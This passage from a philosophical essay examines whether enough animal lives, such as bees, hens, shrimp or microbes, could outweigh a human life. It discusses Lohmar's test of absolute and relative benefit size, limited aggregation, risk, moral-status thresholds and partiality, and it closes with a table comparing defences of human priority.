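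Lohmar sees no good reason to trust our line between large and small benefits over the one that high-welfare beings would draw. He expects they would put it above our largest benefits, just as we put it above an insect's. This counts against the reply that human benefits are large in absolute terms and insect benefits are small.

He also gives two positive arguments, the first of which appeals to fairness. Some people worry that health systems discriminate against disabled people if they favour patients who can expect more welfare. Whatever we think about choosing between equal numbers of patients, it would obviously be unfair to save one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people. Lohmar thinks it would likewise be unfair to put one human life before any number of lives in a low-welfare species. A believer in hierarchy could answer that disabled people are our equals and insects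 are not. But that would explain only why an insect counts for less than a person, not why a billion insects could never outweigh one person.

Lohmar's other argument appeals to empathy. A bee's life is short and its joys may be faint, but they are all it has. The bee may be unable to think about this, so he asks what view would be appropriate for an individual with so little capacity for welfare. From that view, the greatest joy the bee can have is a highlight of its life. He thinks it would be arrogant to treat the bee's largest goods as irrelevant whenever our largest goods are at stake. The argument shows that a benefit can be important to a bee without being large, but Korsgaard could accept that and still deny that such benefits add up.

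### Headaches, bees and human lives

Lohmar proposes that we compare benefits by their absolute size, which is how much welfare they add, and by their relative size, which is how much they add compared with something like the individual's own welfare range. A benefit is relevant to a competing one if, by either measure, it is large enough in comparison.

Suppose relieving a headache and saving a bee's life each add one unit of welfare, saving a human life adds a million, and saving a high-welfare being's life adds a trillion. Suppose also that the welfare added by saving a life equals that individual's whole welfare range. With these invented figures, the test gives the following results.

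| Choice | Absolute sizes | Relative sizes | Can numbers outweigh the single life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches or one human life | 1 and 1,000,000 | 0.000001 and 1 | No |
| Headaches or one bee's life | 1 and 1 | 0.000001 and 1 | Yes |
| Bees' lives or one human life | 1 and 1,000,000 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Human lives or one high-welfare life | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 and 1 | Yes |

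If we looked only at relative size, we would have to save one bee's life rather than spare every human a headache, because a headache is trivial compared with a whole human life. Considering absolute size as well avoids this.

Lohmar measures relative size by what the individual could achieve, because some individuals have a much smaller welfare range than is normal for their species. He accepts that headaches could count against a human life if the patients were so severely disabled that relieving the headaches made a significant difference to the best lives they could have. He leaves open whether headaches should also count when the patients have ordinary capacities but are very badly off.

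If this test is right, the lives of enough small animals could outweigh a human life, however little welfare each animal has. Even a sentient microbe with a trillionth of a bee's welfare would have its whole life at stake, so enough microbes could outweigh a human. Some people will see that as a reason to reject the test. Lohmar calls his proposal tentative and says someone may yet find a principle that stops small animals' lives from outweighing ours without also stopping our lives from outweighing those of beings with higher welfare.

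### A chain from humans to insects

A chain of species creates another difficulty for blocks. *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (O'Brien 2024) gives an example in which a million happy humans have less total welfare than two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy as the humans. Four million dogs, each more than half as happy as a chimpanzee, have even more. After enough steps, trillions of barely sentient oysters have the most. Including extinct ancestors such as *Homo erectus* could make the steps smaller.

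We can build a similar chain for saving lives. Suppose there are seven steps from humans to insects, and at each step ten animals of the simpler kind matter as much as one of the kind before. Ten million insects then matter as much as one human. At a rate of 100 to one, the number is a hundred trillion, which is still finite. A defender of lexical priority has to reject at least one step and say that no number of animals of one kind could outweigh a single animal of a slightly more complex kind. That is hard to believe about any two neighbouring kinds.

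Limited aggregation offers a better reply, because relevance need not be transitive. In Tomlin's cases, mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, and severe impairment is relevant to death, but mild impairment isn't relevant to death. Similarly, a mouse's life could count against a dog's, and a dog's against a human's, without a mouse's counting against a human's.

On this view, if we should choose A over B and B over C, it doesn't follow that we should choose A over C. Tomlin thinks even utilitarians should accept this. Suppose A, B and C are people, and we have one gift to give. Onlookers would be happiest if A received it, less happy if B did and least happy if C did, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian could then be right to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

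The drawback is that an option we will not take can change what we should do. In Lohmar's test, with the figures in the table, two million bees outweigh one human life and three million headaches outweigh two million bees, but no number of headaches outweighs the human life. If we can only relieve the headaches or save the bees, we should relieve the headaches. If we could also save the human, and every claim has to be relevant to the strongest one, the headaches no longer count, so we should save the bees and let the human die.

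Voorhoeve defends this pattern in human cases. In his example, you may keep your spare room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker, since taking her in would be generous but not required. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may no longer leave the room empty, but you may take in the asylum seeker instead of your friend. The promise changes which options are permissible even though you don't keep it. Privitera argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2017) that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems that such cycles create. Voorhoeve's example does show that an option can matter even if you don't choose it, but a promise is a more familiar reason for this than the presence of a human whom nobody will save.

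Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". On some versions of the view, a losing group can win after gaining fewer and weaker claims than its rival gains. On others, two losing groups can win when combined. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* is a reply to Horton. A defender who relies on relevance to escape the chain has to answer these objections too.

### Tiny risks to a human life

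Rules that stop numbers from deciding also have to handle cases where a human life is only slightly at risk. Suppose a barn with 100,000 hens inside is on fire, and a firefighter who goes in has a one in a million chance of dying. If avoiding any risk to a human life took priority over saving any number of hens, she would have to let them burn. Few people would accept this, since people take larger risks for much less important reasons.

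We could instead reduce the weight of the firefighter's claim in proportion to her risk, so that the hens outweigh it. But if a different firefighter attends each of a million such fires, we should expect about one death, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. We would then probably lose a human life to save hens, although we had said that no number of hens could justify this.

Defenders of limited aggregation differ about such cases. Tomlin reports that Michael Otsuka would not add up many people's low risks of death against one person's certainty of serious harm. If each firefighter's tiny risk is a weak claim, a block would protect people only from larger dangers. Voorhoeve, by contrast, counts the serious burdens that minor illnesses cause in a large population. A cold rarely leads to a life-threatening lung infection, but it will for some people. By the same reasoning,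 almost any national law to protect shrimp might compete with a human life, because inspectors could die driving to farms and the money could have paid for ambulances. If shrimp claims were irrelevant to a human life, the block would forbid nearly every such law.

Governments accept some road deaths for the sake of faster journeys, but a defender could point out that the people who bear those risks also benefit from the roads, while nobody who dies because of a law protecting shrimp benefits from it. This difference is a reason to be more cautious about imposing risks on people for the sake of animals. It doesn't apply to a firefighter who volunteers to save the hens, and it doesn't explain why no number of animals could ever justify the slightest risk.

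### A threshold just below humans

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question the claim that our rationality and emotional depth put us above a threshold that no other animal reaches, and so give us priority over all of them. They find it "suspiciously convenient" to think that humans alone have crossed the threshold that matters most. If our capacities justify this priority, artificial or biologically engineered beings with far greater capacities might claim the same priority over us. We might then have to sacrifice major human interests to spare such beings even modest harms.

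A defender can reply that status stops rising once a being is a person. Perhaps status depends on being able to understand and make moral demands. A genius has no higher status than anyone else who can do this, so a superior AI system that was a person would be our equal. This position is consistent and less self-serving than it looks, because it gives full status to Clara, the chimpanzee with an adult human's mind. But it doesn't give full status to Daniel or to infants. The defender must also explain why a difference in capacities just below the threshold matters so much when a much larger difference above it doesn't matter.

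A defence based on partiality can reply that superior beings' higher moral status would give us reason to put them first, but their partiality to one another would not. We could favour humans while they favoured their own kind, and neither side would have to accept that the other mattered more. But partiality would also permit them to favour one another over us, just as it permits us to favour humans over shrimp, and our ties to other humans would give them no reason to stop. A partialist who wants a rule that stops numbers from deciding also has to explain why the permission to favour humans has no limit.

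The suspicion of self-interest means that a defender needs a reason for placing the threshold where it is that would still seem good to someone below it or far above it. The suspicion alone doesn't prove that the threshold is in the wrong place.

The table shows what role numbers play in each defence of human priority, and what else the defence would need to keep numbers from determining the outcome.

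| Defence | Without a further premise | What a block would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have larger interests | Discounts animal interests | A rule that compares individuals one at a time or ignores much smaller claims |
| Being human is a basic reason (Williams) | Leaves the weight open | A reason why concern for humans has no limit, or a refusal to add interests across beings |
| Species membership gives extra weight (Steinbock) | Discounts | Lexical priority for vital human interests, or a rule that makes animals' weaker claims irrelevant |
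| Species membership gives rights (Cohen) | Blocks sacrificing humans, but leaves aid open | A right to aid that animal interests can't override |
| Only some beings can be wronged (Scanlon) | Blocks only if it excludes the animals and puts duties to people first | Reasons for both of those claims |
| Modal personism and hierarchy (Kagan) | Discounts | A status low enough to make animal claims irrelevant, or absolute rights for persons together with a rule about aid |
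| Partiality based on relationships or projects | Permits a discount | A permission with no upper limit |
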